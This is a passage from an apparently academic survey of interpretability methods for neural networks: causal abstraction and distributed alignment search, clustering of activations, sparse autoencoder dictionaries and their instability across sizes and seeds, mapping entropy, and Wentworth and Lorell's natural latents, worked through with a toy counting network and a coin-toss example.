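| Nothing | (0, 1, +1) | no | no | yes |
| First two coordinates | (−1, 0, +1) | no | yes | no |
| Third coordinate | (0, 1, −1) | no | no | yes |
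| First coordinate only | (−1, 1, +1) | no | yes | yes |

Exchanging the first two coordinates should have the same effect as setting K to 2 in the simpler model. It does, since the "yes" comes after two more a's instead of three. Exchanging the third coordinate changes no later answer. If the source had been "aaaaab", whose count is also 1, exchanging the first two coordinates would have changed no later answer either, because both states are in the class K = 1.

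The exchange in the last row fails. The network then outputs "yes" twice in succession while reading a's, which the simpler model does not do for any value of K. The first coordinate alone therefore does not encode the count.

### Distributed alignment search

Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees lets the first coordinate carry a variable of its own. Counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 then fall in the four quadrants, with the signs (+, +), (−, +), (−, −) and (+, −). The two signs act as two switches, A and B, each of which is on when its coordinate is negative. Each a sets B to A's old setting and A to the opposite of B's old setting. If the base has count 1 and the source has count 3, replacing only the base's first rotated coordinate with the source's gives (+, +), which is count 0, as the two-switch model predicts.

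Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables, so researchers have to search for the axes that represent it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for this purpose in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

1. Choose a simpler causal model, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each variable.
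2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix R.
3. Replace the chosen dimensions of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the output with what the simpler model gives after the corresponding exchange.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

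If b and s are the two activation vectors, steps 2 to 4 put the following vector in place of b:

R⁻¹(P₀Rb + P₁Rs).

P₁ keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. R is an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activations so that parts of the result can be matched to variables. The search changes only R, not the network or the simpler model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable, which the researcher previously had to choose.

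Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of exchanges after which the network's output matches the simpler model's. A score of 100% over all inputs means the outputs match after every exchange, and a lower score measures how closely the simpler model approximates the network. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, chance accuracy is 50%.

### The hierarchical equality task

The standard example is a task that psychologists use to test relational reasoning in young children and animals. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is true if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. In symbols, the answer is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). So the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). The obvious method is to check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results.

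In 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on this task, with random vectors as the objects. It answered perfectly, even for vectors that it had not seen in training. They then tested three simpler models, all of which also give the right answer for every input. The first has a variable for each of the two equalities. The second has a variable only for the left equality, and the third only for the identity of the first object. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 exchanged dimensions, the interchange-intervention accuracies were:

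| Variables in the simpler model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Without a rotation, the best score for both equalities was only 0.73. A researcher restricted to whole neurons would probably have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two equalities.

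Geiger, Wu and colleagues report the best of three runs, measured on the same data they used to fit the rotation, so these figures are somewhat inflated. As a check, they applied the search to untrained random networks that perform the task only at chance. In small networks the search couldn't raise the score. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, the score did rise, because the search had more random structure to exploit. A high score therefore means less when the hidden layer is very large.

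They also tested whether the part of the state that carries "x₁ = x₂" consists of separate records of the objects. They used a second rotation to search that part for the identity of the first object, and the search scored 0.51, no better than chance. The network thus seems to treat (A, A) and (B, B) alike at this point.

A second experiment turned out differently. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". A variable for whether one word entails the other reached an accuracy of 1.00. But the part of the state that carried this variable split almost perfectly (0.98) into a separate record of each word. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately and not yet merged the pairs that share a relation. So even a perfect score for a category doesn't show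 that the network has discarded the differences between the category's members.

### Inputs on which an abstraction holds

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. An accuracy of 78% might mean that the simpler model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by looking at individual pairs of inputs. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if exchanges in both directions give the outputs that the simpler model predicts.

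This relation is not transitive, so it does not sort the inputs into equivalence classes. Li and colleagues therefore search for large buckets of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are consistent, then train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket. Inputs in the same bucket can have different values of the variable, as long as exchanges between them work as predicted.

In their first test, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or r", where each letter stands for a simple comparison between tokens. A simpler model whose only variable was the final answer scored about 78% at one place in the network. The largest bucket there consisted mainly of inputs for which "p and q" is false. For those inputs the answer equals r, so a part of the state that carries only r can be mistaken for one that carries the answer. They then added a variable for "p and q", repeated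 the procedure, and recovered the whole formula. They could also reject "(p or r) and (q or r)", which no test of the answers alone could have excluded because it gives the same answer as the original formula for every input.

They next examined Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, on texts that list ten events such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then ask who filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the name through the event's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with this. The hypothesis worked well for questions about the first three events or the last, and badly for those in between. A rule based on position alone selected inputs with 90% accuracy, and a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%. So "the model looks up the event by its position" describes the model well for some questions and poorly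 for others, even though it answers over 98% of them correctly.

The third case is less convincing. Li and colleagues studied a part of Llama-3.1-8B's state that was supposed to carry the language spoken in a city. Exchanging this part scored only 14.3% on new examples, but the method found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities within which exchanges scored about 98%. An exchange that does nothing would also pass when both cities share a language, so the high scores are little evidence that this part carries the language. Li and colleagues conclude that it doesn't represent language in general.

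### One latent state for many episodes

If a network groups inputs by their role in a computation, it may also reuse a single internal component for the whole group. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose that language models do this. They start from a definition of sameness for inputs. Two inputs x and x′ have the same type if

ρ(f(x; c)) = ρ(f(x′; c)) for every context c in a chosen range.

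Here f is the computation the researcher wants to study, as the model performs it with its current parameters, and ρ keeps only the distinctions that matter for f. The Myhill-Nerode relation is the special case where the contexts are continuations and the outcome is the yes-or-no answer.

Inputs of one type may activate a shared component, which Park and Choi call a lifted state. They describe it as a filter that determines how strongly each input activates the component, and a value that the component adds to the representation. Sharing helps a model extend a rule to new cases, but it makes exceptions hard to learn because changing the value for a few inputs changes it for the rest.

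Park and Choi tested this prediction with numbers from 1 to 1,000. They first taught models to label multiples of 2 and of 5 "positive" and multiples of 3 "negative", leaving out all multiples of 4. The models generally extended the "positive" label to multiples of 4. Park and Choi then taught them that multiples of 4 are "negative", while repeating the earlier examples with their old labels. Most models learned the exception but began to mislabel other even numbers. Accuracy fell less on multiples of 5, which are also labeled "positive", so a general drift towards "negative" doesn't explain the whole effect. The pattern appeared in seven models from three families, and also when the examples were in the prompt and the parameters didn't change.

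Park and Choi describe this evidence as behavioural because they did not look for the shared component inside the models. A simpler explanation is that the representations of similar-looking numbers overlap, which could produce the same errors without a reusable state for the rule. Multiples of 4 end in an even digit, like other even numbers, while every multiple of 5 in the test was odd because the test excluded numbers divisible by both 2 and 5. An interchange intervention on the proposed component would help decide between the two explanations.

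### Classes relative to a computation

All these methods need a candidate algorithm before they can group states. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the strategy as choosing an algorithm and then searching for it in the network. Different algorithms can group the same states differently, even if they all fit the network perfectly.

In the counting network, the model with the variable K puts counts 0 and 3 in different classes, as predictive equivalence does. In the model with two switches, A is off for both counts, so they are the same with respect to A. The grouping by A isn't closed, because one more a turns A on from count 0 but leaves it off from count 3. A is still a legitimate variable, because B supplies the missing information. Whether counts 0 and 3 are the same state therefore depends on which variable is meant.

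Once a researcher has fixed the simpler model, the place in the network and the permitted alignment maps, the network determines the outcome of each exchange, so the chosen model can still turn out to be wrong. The model with a variable for the first object's identity solves the equality task perfectly, but it scored at chance on the exchanges.

Networks that make mistakes raise a harder problem. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and so answers wrongly. Under the equality model, the network has misrepresented the pair. A more complicated model that includes this exception fits the network exactly, and under that model the network made no internal error. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated model. They suggest that the simpler model may still explain more, for example if it predicts new cases better or if the larger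 system containing the network treats the answer as an error to correct.

Geiger, Harding and Icard would judge candidate computations by how well they generalise. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also manage it with arrows, if he or she can tell up from down. For language models, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict behaviour on new versions of a task. The restriction to linear maps matters because Sutter and colleagues have proved that with unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm even under an unrestricted map, but they don't expect the resulting categories to predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

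## States grouped by where they lie in activation space

Testing a causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm, so the test will miss any category that appears in none of the candidates. For the third answer, researchers instead record a network's activations on many inputs, without first choosing a task or variable, and look for structure such as dense clusters or recurring directions. They group together states that fall in the same cluster or extend along the same direction.

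Grouping states by where they lie in activation space can reveal categories that nobody had thought of. The geometry should also matter because each layer computes a mostly smooth function of the layer before it. Two states that lie very close together therefore have nearly the same effect on the next layer.

### Clusters as carriers of content

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that clusters of activation patterns carry a neural network's content (what its states are about). He begins with networks that classify an input in a single pass through one or more hidden layers. Each pattern of activation across a hidden layer of n units is a point in an n-dimensional space. After training, the points for correctly classified inputs often fall into fairly separate clusters.

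The usual alternative at the time was to interpret each unit separately and treat a whole pattern as a combination of what its units stand for. Shea objects that single units tend to respond to complicated mixtures of properties, and that adding or removing one unit changes the interpretation of every pattern. Two networks that learn the same task also end up with different units. He wants a description that leaves out such details, could capture the network's mechanism, and can apply to other networks trained on the same task.

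He also wants it to help explain why trained networks often correctly classify inputs that were not in the training set. Clusters can help explain this because, if a new input shares the relevant property with earlier inputs and lands in their cluster, the later layers process it in the way that already worked for those inputs.

Shea's main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written text into phonemes, the sounds of speech. Its makers, Sejnowski and Rosenberg, paired each hidden state with its nearest neighbour, then paired the pairs, and so on until they had a tree. The tree showed a broad division between vowels and consonants. Nobody had to propose this division beforehand, but the training targets probably encouraged it. Each target listed features of how a speaker produces the phoneme, such as voicing and vowel height, so vowels and consonants had largely different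 targets.

### Clusters before training

Clusters can also appear for reasons unrelated to the task. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) had already shown this for recurrent networks. Other researchers had trained such networks to predict the next symbol in strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial language used in psychology experiments. They found that the states clustered by the most recent symbols and attributed the clustering to training.

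Kolen ran an untrained network with two state units and random weights on all Reber strings of up to eight symbols. The network's states still clustered by the last two symbols. Those symbols determine the Reber grammar's current state, so the clusters matched the grammar's states.

The clusters form because each symbol applies a fixed map to the state, and with random weights these maps normally shrink distances. If every map reduces the distance between two states to at most a fraction c of its previous value, two strings that end in the same n symbols lead to states at most cⁿ times the width of the state space apart. Recent symbols therefore determine roughly where a state lies, and older symbols have progressively less effect. Kolen concludes that training mostly adjusts how the network maps the clusters to outputs.

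The Reber grammar suits this explanation unusually well because the correct prediction depends only on recent symbols. The network that counts a's modulo 4 could not work this way. The strings "a" and "aa", each followed by n b's, have different counts but end in the same n symbols, so a network whose maps all shrink distances would bring their states together as n grows. The counting network keeps the states apart because neither symbol's map shrinks distances in the first two coordinates.

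Kolen allows that cluster analysis may suit single-pass networks, the kind Shea starts from. Even for these, an untrained network of the same design is a sensible control, because clusters that also appear in it are not evidence of learning.

### Eight clusters for four counts

Clusters in a trained network's activations may not match the classes that matter to its behaviour. If the counting network's activations are slightly noisy, its recorded states form eight tight clusters, one for each combination of the count and m, the number that records the last symbol. Only the count, which has four possible values, affects later answers. An analysis that finds all eight clusters keeps different counts separate, but it doesn't show which clusters lead to the same later answers.

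Asking for fewer clusters gives worse groupings. Suppose m takes the values +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1. This doesn't change any answers, but states with different values of m are now at least 6 apart, while states with the same value are at most 2 apart. A standard two-cluster analysis therefore groups the states by their last symbol, which is irrelevant to the task. The tightest four clusters are no better, since each mixes two neighbouring counts and contains only one value of m.

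If two states are close together in one layer, there is reason to expect the next layer to treat them similarly. Distance is not a reason to expect different treatment because, as Shea acknowledges, the next layer may bring distant points together. A researcher could instead measure the distance between two states by how differently they affect later layers, which would remove m from the comparison. The grouping would then depend on what the network uses, but the researcher would have to choose which effects to measure.

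### Directions and sparse autoencoders

A state may also have several properties at once, but clustering assigns it to only one group. The linear representation hypothesis instead holds that a network represents a feature, such as a text being in French, as a direction in activation space. The further a state extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

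x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

Here x is the activation vector, each f is the direction of one feature, and the coefficients a are mostly zero and never negative. The number of features m can be much larger than the number of dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

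A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. Its encoder computes a list of coefficients z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation vector:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the entry for that direction is active when its coefficient is above zero. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

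‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the coefficients, so a larger λ leads to fewer nonzero coefficients and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the directions at length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest coefficients and needs no penalty.

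This loss has no task-specific term. Researchers find out afterwards what an entry stands for, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active or having a language model describe them.

### Turning features into classes

Dozens of a dictionary's entries are typically active in a single state, so the groups of states defined by each entry overlap rather than forming separate classes.

For a single entry i, a threshold t divides the states into two classes, those with zᵢ > t and the rest. A state would then "represent fear" if a fear entry is above its threshold. Each entry has its own partition, much as each variable does in a causal abstraction. Combining these partitions gives a single one in which two states count as the same if exactly the same entries are above their thresholds. This grouping is far too fine. If 64 of 16,384 entries are active in each state, there are more than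 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations, so two states would rarely share one.

The threshold also needs a justification. Zero is the obvious choice, and a variant called JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. But both depend on how the autoencoder trades accuracy against sparsity, and the original network need not behave differently above and below either threshold.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked whether entries in a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B are active on everything their names suggest. For each entry, they showed a language model texts that activate it, asked for ten similar texts, and tested whether the entry was active on those. Of 1,347 entries with highly interpretable examples, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters who didn't know where each text came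 from judged that 79% of the texts that failed to activate an entry were indistinguishable from its real examples.

That is about 6% of the interpretable entries, so most did well. But Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly four fifths of the entries they sampled, because those were rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened texts. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, in which an entry for mathematics, for example, may stay inactive on a text about algebra when a separate algebra entry is active, because training for sparsity favors one active entry over two. The class "above threshold for mathematics" then omits such algebra texts.

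### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a network's features are directions that exist independently of the autoencoder, good dictionaries for the same layer should contain the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is left out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

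To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Adding an entry should improve the reconstruction if it carries new information, and worsen it if it only repeats what the smaller dictionary already contains, because that information is then counted twice.

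Many entries from the larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts that activated it, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.589 higher than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.293 higher. So the smaller dictionary was missing something, but this alone doesn't rule out a complete dictionary at some larger size.

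Larger dictionaries also contained entries that each resembled several entries of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each of three colours and three shapes has six entries, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine entries can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one.

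The counting network shows how the loss leads to this outcome. One dictionary has six directions, one for each count and one for each value of m (again +1 or −1). Each state is the sum of two of these directions, each with a coefficient of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A second dictionary has eight directions, one for each complete state. Each state uses one direction with a coefficient of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the states perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, although none of its directions represents a count. An autoencoder with only six directions cannot learn the second dictionary, so whether "count 2" appears as a feature can depend on the size of the dictionary.

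To test whether entries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder. It reconstructed 49,152 directions from 2,304 meta-entries, using about four for each direction. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. They also gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's active meta-entries and asked it to pick the matching entry from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

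The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes one entry from another remained unexplained. The result also concerns only how directions can be written as sums, and it would take an intervention to show that later layers of GPT-2 treat "Einstein" as a combination of parts.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary, while Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity between paired entries.

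A pair of entries counted as shared if both their encoder and their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched entries had clear interpretations, so interpretability is weak evidence that another run would produce the same entry.

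However, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that training was robust to the seed, based on two seeds and three layers. Paulo and Belrose think the discrepancy comes partly from the type of autoencoder and the size of the dictionary. They found more overlap with the older L1 penalty than with TopK, and in small dictionaries than in large ones.

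In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other dictionaries contained a similar direction. The average was about 75%, but few entries were near it. Many reappeared in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none.

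Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of entries from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable entries as stable ones because unstable entries are active less often. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original state. Descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable entries, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles or meaning.

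The unstable entries changed individually from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same part of activation space each time, so they weren't simply noise. For example, if states are spread evenly around a circle, two perpendicular axes describe them equally well at any angle, so the angle depends on the starting weights while the plane of the circle stays the same. In such a region, the geometry determines a subspace but doesn't divide it into categories.

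### Comparisons with random directions

Researchers usually can't check a dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 in each sample. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real dictionaries. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity.

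All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all for common features, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and another type recovered 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions, and whether it finds the right ones can depend on its type. Real features may not behave like random, independent directions, so these percentages are weak evidence about language models.

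Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder they fixed at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary training on most measures. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary training, and scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, on a test of whether descriptions predict when entries are active. It matched or exceeded ordinary training on a test of targeted edits, such as changing the country the model assigns to Paris without changing the language. The fully fixed versions explained only 58% to 60% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But random decoder directions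 could match ordinary training on a test of whether a single entry can identify a concept, where both scored 0.70.

The soft-frozen autoencoder can learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully fixed versions are therefore the better test of what random directions can do, and their lower scores show that training the directions helps. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general. High scores on these tests do not establish that a dictionary contains the network's own features.

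### The most active entries

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) list what a dictionary needs for its entries to serve as basic units of explanation. Each entry should stand for one concept, and no two entries should stand for the same concept. The dictionary should cover all the relevant concepts, contain no entries that are never active, and use only a few entries per input. These criteria depend on a set of concepts at a fixed level of detail, so we can't use them to decide whether "Einstein" or "scientist" is the right unit.

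The evaluation covered more than 600 autoencoders, with particular attention to the entries that account for most of the activation on a typical input. For each sampled entry, a language model received a description and three texts, and had to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the entry. Guessing gives the right order 17% of the time. Accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% for the rest. This small gap was absent in two of the seven types of autoencoder. Redundancy differed more, with the most dominant quarter having 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates (entries whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

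A dictionary entry can define a category by the contexts that activate it or by its effect on the model's output, and the two categories can differ. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one of two near-duplicate entries was active on the word "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each entry's decoder direction to the model's state in places where neither entry was active. Both directions made the same target word, "aim", more likely by similar amounts. The entries define two categories by context, but their effects on the output were almost the same in this test.

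### Dictionaries as tools

Dictionaries can still be useful despite these results. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. An entry can help someone detect a topic or change a model's behaviour even if another seed would not have produced it. Gerasimov and colleagues made a more stable dictionary by pooling entries from several runs and keeping the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

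This defence works better for claims that a useful direction exists than for claims that none does. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. That check requires a complete dictionary, but a feature missing from one dictionary may well appear in a larger one or in one trained with another seed. Choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task also gives up part of the original advantage of geometry, which was that it could find categories before anyone had chosen a task.

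### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

Mapping entropy provides a criterion for grouping states without a dictionary or a measure of distance. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) record only whether each hidden neuron's activation is positive or negative, so every input produces a pattern φ of plus and minus signs. They then keep some neurons and ignore the rest, which merges all patterns that match on the kept neurons. This is a coarse-graining in the strict sense, unlike a dictionary of directions.

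They then ask how well the reduced description preserves the frequencies of the full patterns. If p(φ) is how often a pattern occurs, they add up the frequencies within each class and divide the total equally among its members, which gives p̄(φ). The mapping entropy is

S = Σ p(φ) log(p(φ) / p̄(φ)), summed over all patterns.

It is zero if all patterns within each class were already equally common. The method searches for the selection of a given size with the smallest S, without using labels or outputs.

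In one test, Mele and colleagues built a network whose ten hidden neurons were exact copies of two original ones, five of each. When they kept two neurons, the method selected one copy of each original. In a trained network, where the copies were only approximate, it took four neurons to represent both originals equally. In another test, 30 neurons had divided during training into two groups, each of which could perform the classification alone. The best selections came almost entirely from one group, but which group depended on the stage of training and the number of neurons kept. The selected sets usually classified more accurately than random sets of the same size when 8 to 18 neurons were kept, but there was no difference at 22.

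A selection that preserves the frequencies can still discard what the network uses. In the rotated version of the counting network, the signs of the first two coordinates are the switches A and B. If nine out of ten symbols are a's, m is positive nine times out of ten, but the four counts are still equally common over a long string. Ignoring m merges patterns with very unequal frequencies and gives a mapping entropy of 0.37 (with natural logarithms), while ignoring B merges equally frequent patterns and gives zero. The criterion therefore keeps the irrelevant m and discards half of the information about the count. This particular failure could not occur in the tests with synthetic data, because Mele and colleagues had fixed the output weights so that every hidden neuron contributed equally to the answer.

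## Categories taken from structure in the world

Mapping entropy can keep a variable that the network never uses, because it depends only on how often activation patterns occur. Another approach starts with the data the network learned from. If those data have a structure that any good learner must learn, categories based on that structure shouldn't depend on the size of a dictionary, a random seed or even the kind of learner.

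The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. By abstracting, he means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The distant effects of a gas, for example, depend on its temperature and hardly at all on the paths of individual molecules. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same ones.

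There is some evidence that categories come from structure in the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to single out one category among all possible ones, so babies must have largely worked out the candidates before they hear the word. Researchers have also measured some convergence between separately trained networks. But Wentworth and Lorell concede the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's well-known point that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. So they look for an extra condition that would guarantee a translation between the two.

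### Two agents with the same predictions

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate portions of a gas. Their models assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. To explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, Alice's model uses a latent variable A and Bob's uses a latent variable B, neither of which is observed directly. When can Alice be sure that A is a function of B, whichever B Bob uses?

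The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable B mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once B is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | b) = P(x₁ | b) P(x₂ | b) for all values.

A latent variable A is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either of them is enough to work it out:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

A natural latent is a variable that can be estimated from any of several parts of a system and that, once known, leaves those parts independent of each other. Temperature comes close for a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable portion gives nearly the same reading, and the remaining details of distant portions are nearly independent.

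Wentworth and Lorell prove that if A and B both mediate, Alice has her guarantee exactly when A is also redundant. To see why redundancy is enough, fix a value b of Bob's variable. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these are always the same number, A. For any value v, therefore,

P(A = v | b) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | b) P(f₂(X₂) = v | b) = P(A = v | b)².

Because only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, A has only one possible value given b, so A is a function of B. This works even if Bob has never thought of A. A is a function of the observables, so his model already assigns probabilities to it.

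Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable B, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. A is then a function of B only if X₁ determines A. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ must determine A as well.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. So any two natural latents over the same observables are the same variable up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell expect trained systems to favour natural latents because of these properties. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel does best to carry the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with missing inputs does well to rely on what several inputs reveal.

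In the counting task from earlier sections, the count of a's modulo 4 is a natural latent if the a's and b's are random and the data include the correct answers. Let X₁ be everything before some point in the string and X₂ a long stretch after it. We can find the count at that point from X₁ by counting forwards, or from X₂ by finding the next "yes" and counting the a's back from there. Given the count, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The last symbol before the cut isn't redundant, since nothing later depends on it, and the parity of the count doesn't mediate, since it leaves two counts possible. So the data single out the four counts without reference to any network. If the data contained only the symbols and not the answers, X₁ and X₂ would be independent, and the only natural latent would be a constant.

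### A thousand tosses of a coin

Natural latents in real data are nearly always approximate. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and is tossed 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 tosses and X₂ is the rest. Given the bias, X₁ and X₂ are exactly independent, so the bias mediates between them. But each half gives only an estimate of the bias, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02, if the bias is 0.7.

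An estimate is not an exact value, so redundancy fails for the bias as a real number. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the same claim about a die rolled in two batches, but only for the bias "to reasonable precision". How much precision is reasonable depends on how the errors enter the theorem. Entropy measures in bits how uncertain a variable is, on average, once something else is known. If X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about A, and ε_med bits of dependence between them remain once B is known, then

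uncertainty about A given B ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives the theorem from standard inequalities about entropy, without the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use.

Suppose Alice divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal ranges and lets A be the range that contains the bias, while Bob uses a variable that mediates exactly. The table gives approximate values in bits.

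| Number of ranges | Needed to name the range | Uncertainty about A after one half (ε_red) | Limit on uncertainty about A given B | Dependence between halves left by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 | under 0.01 |

With two ranges, Alice records only whether the coin favours heads, and Bob can almost always tell which range she recorded. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the same limit, 0.12 bits, for a similar case with two batches of 1,000 tosses. With 100 ranges, each range is half as wide as the standard error, and the theorem guarantees Bob very little. If Bob's variable is the record of the first 500 tosses, he is left with 2.8 bits of uncertainty about Alice's range, so the problem isn't just a loose bound.

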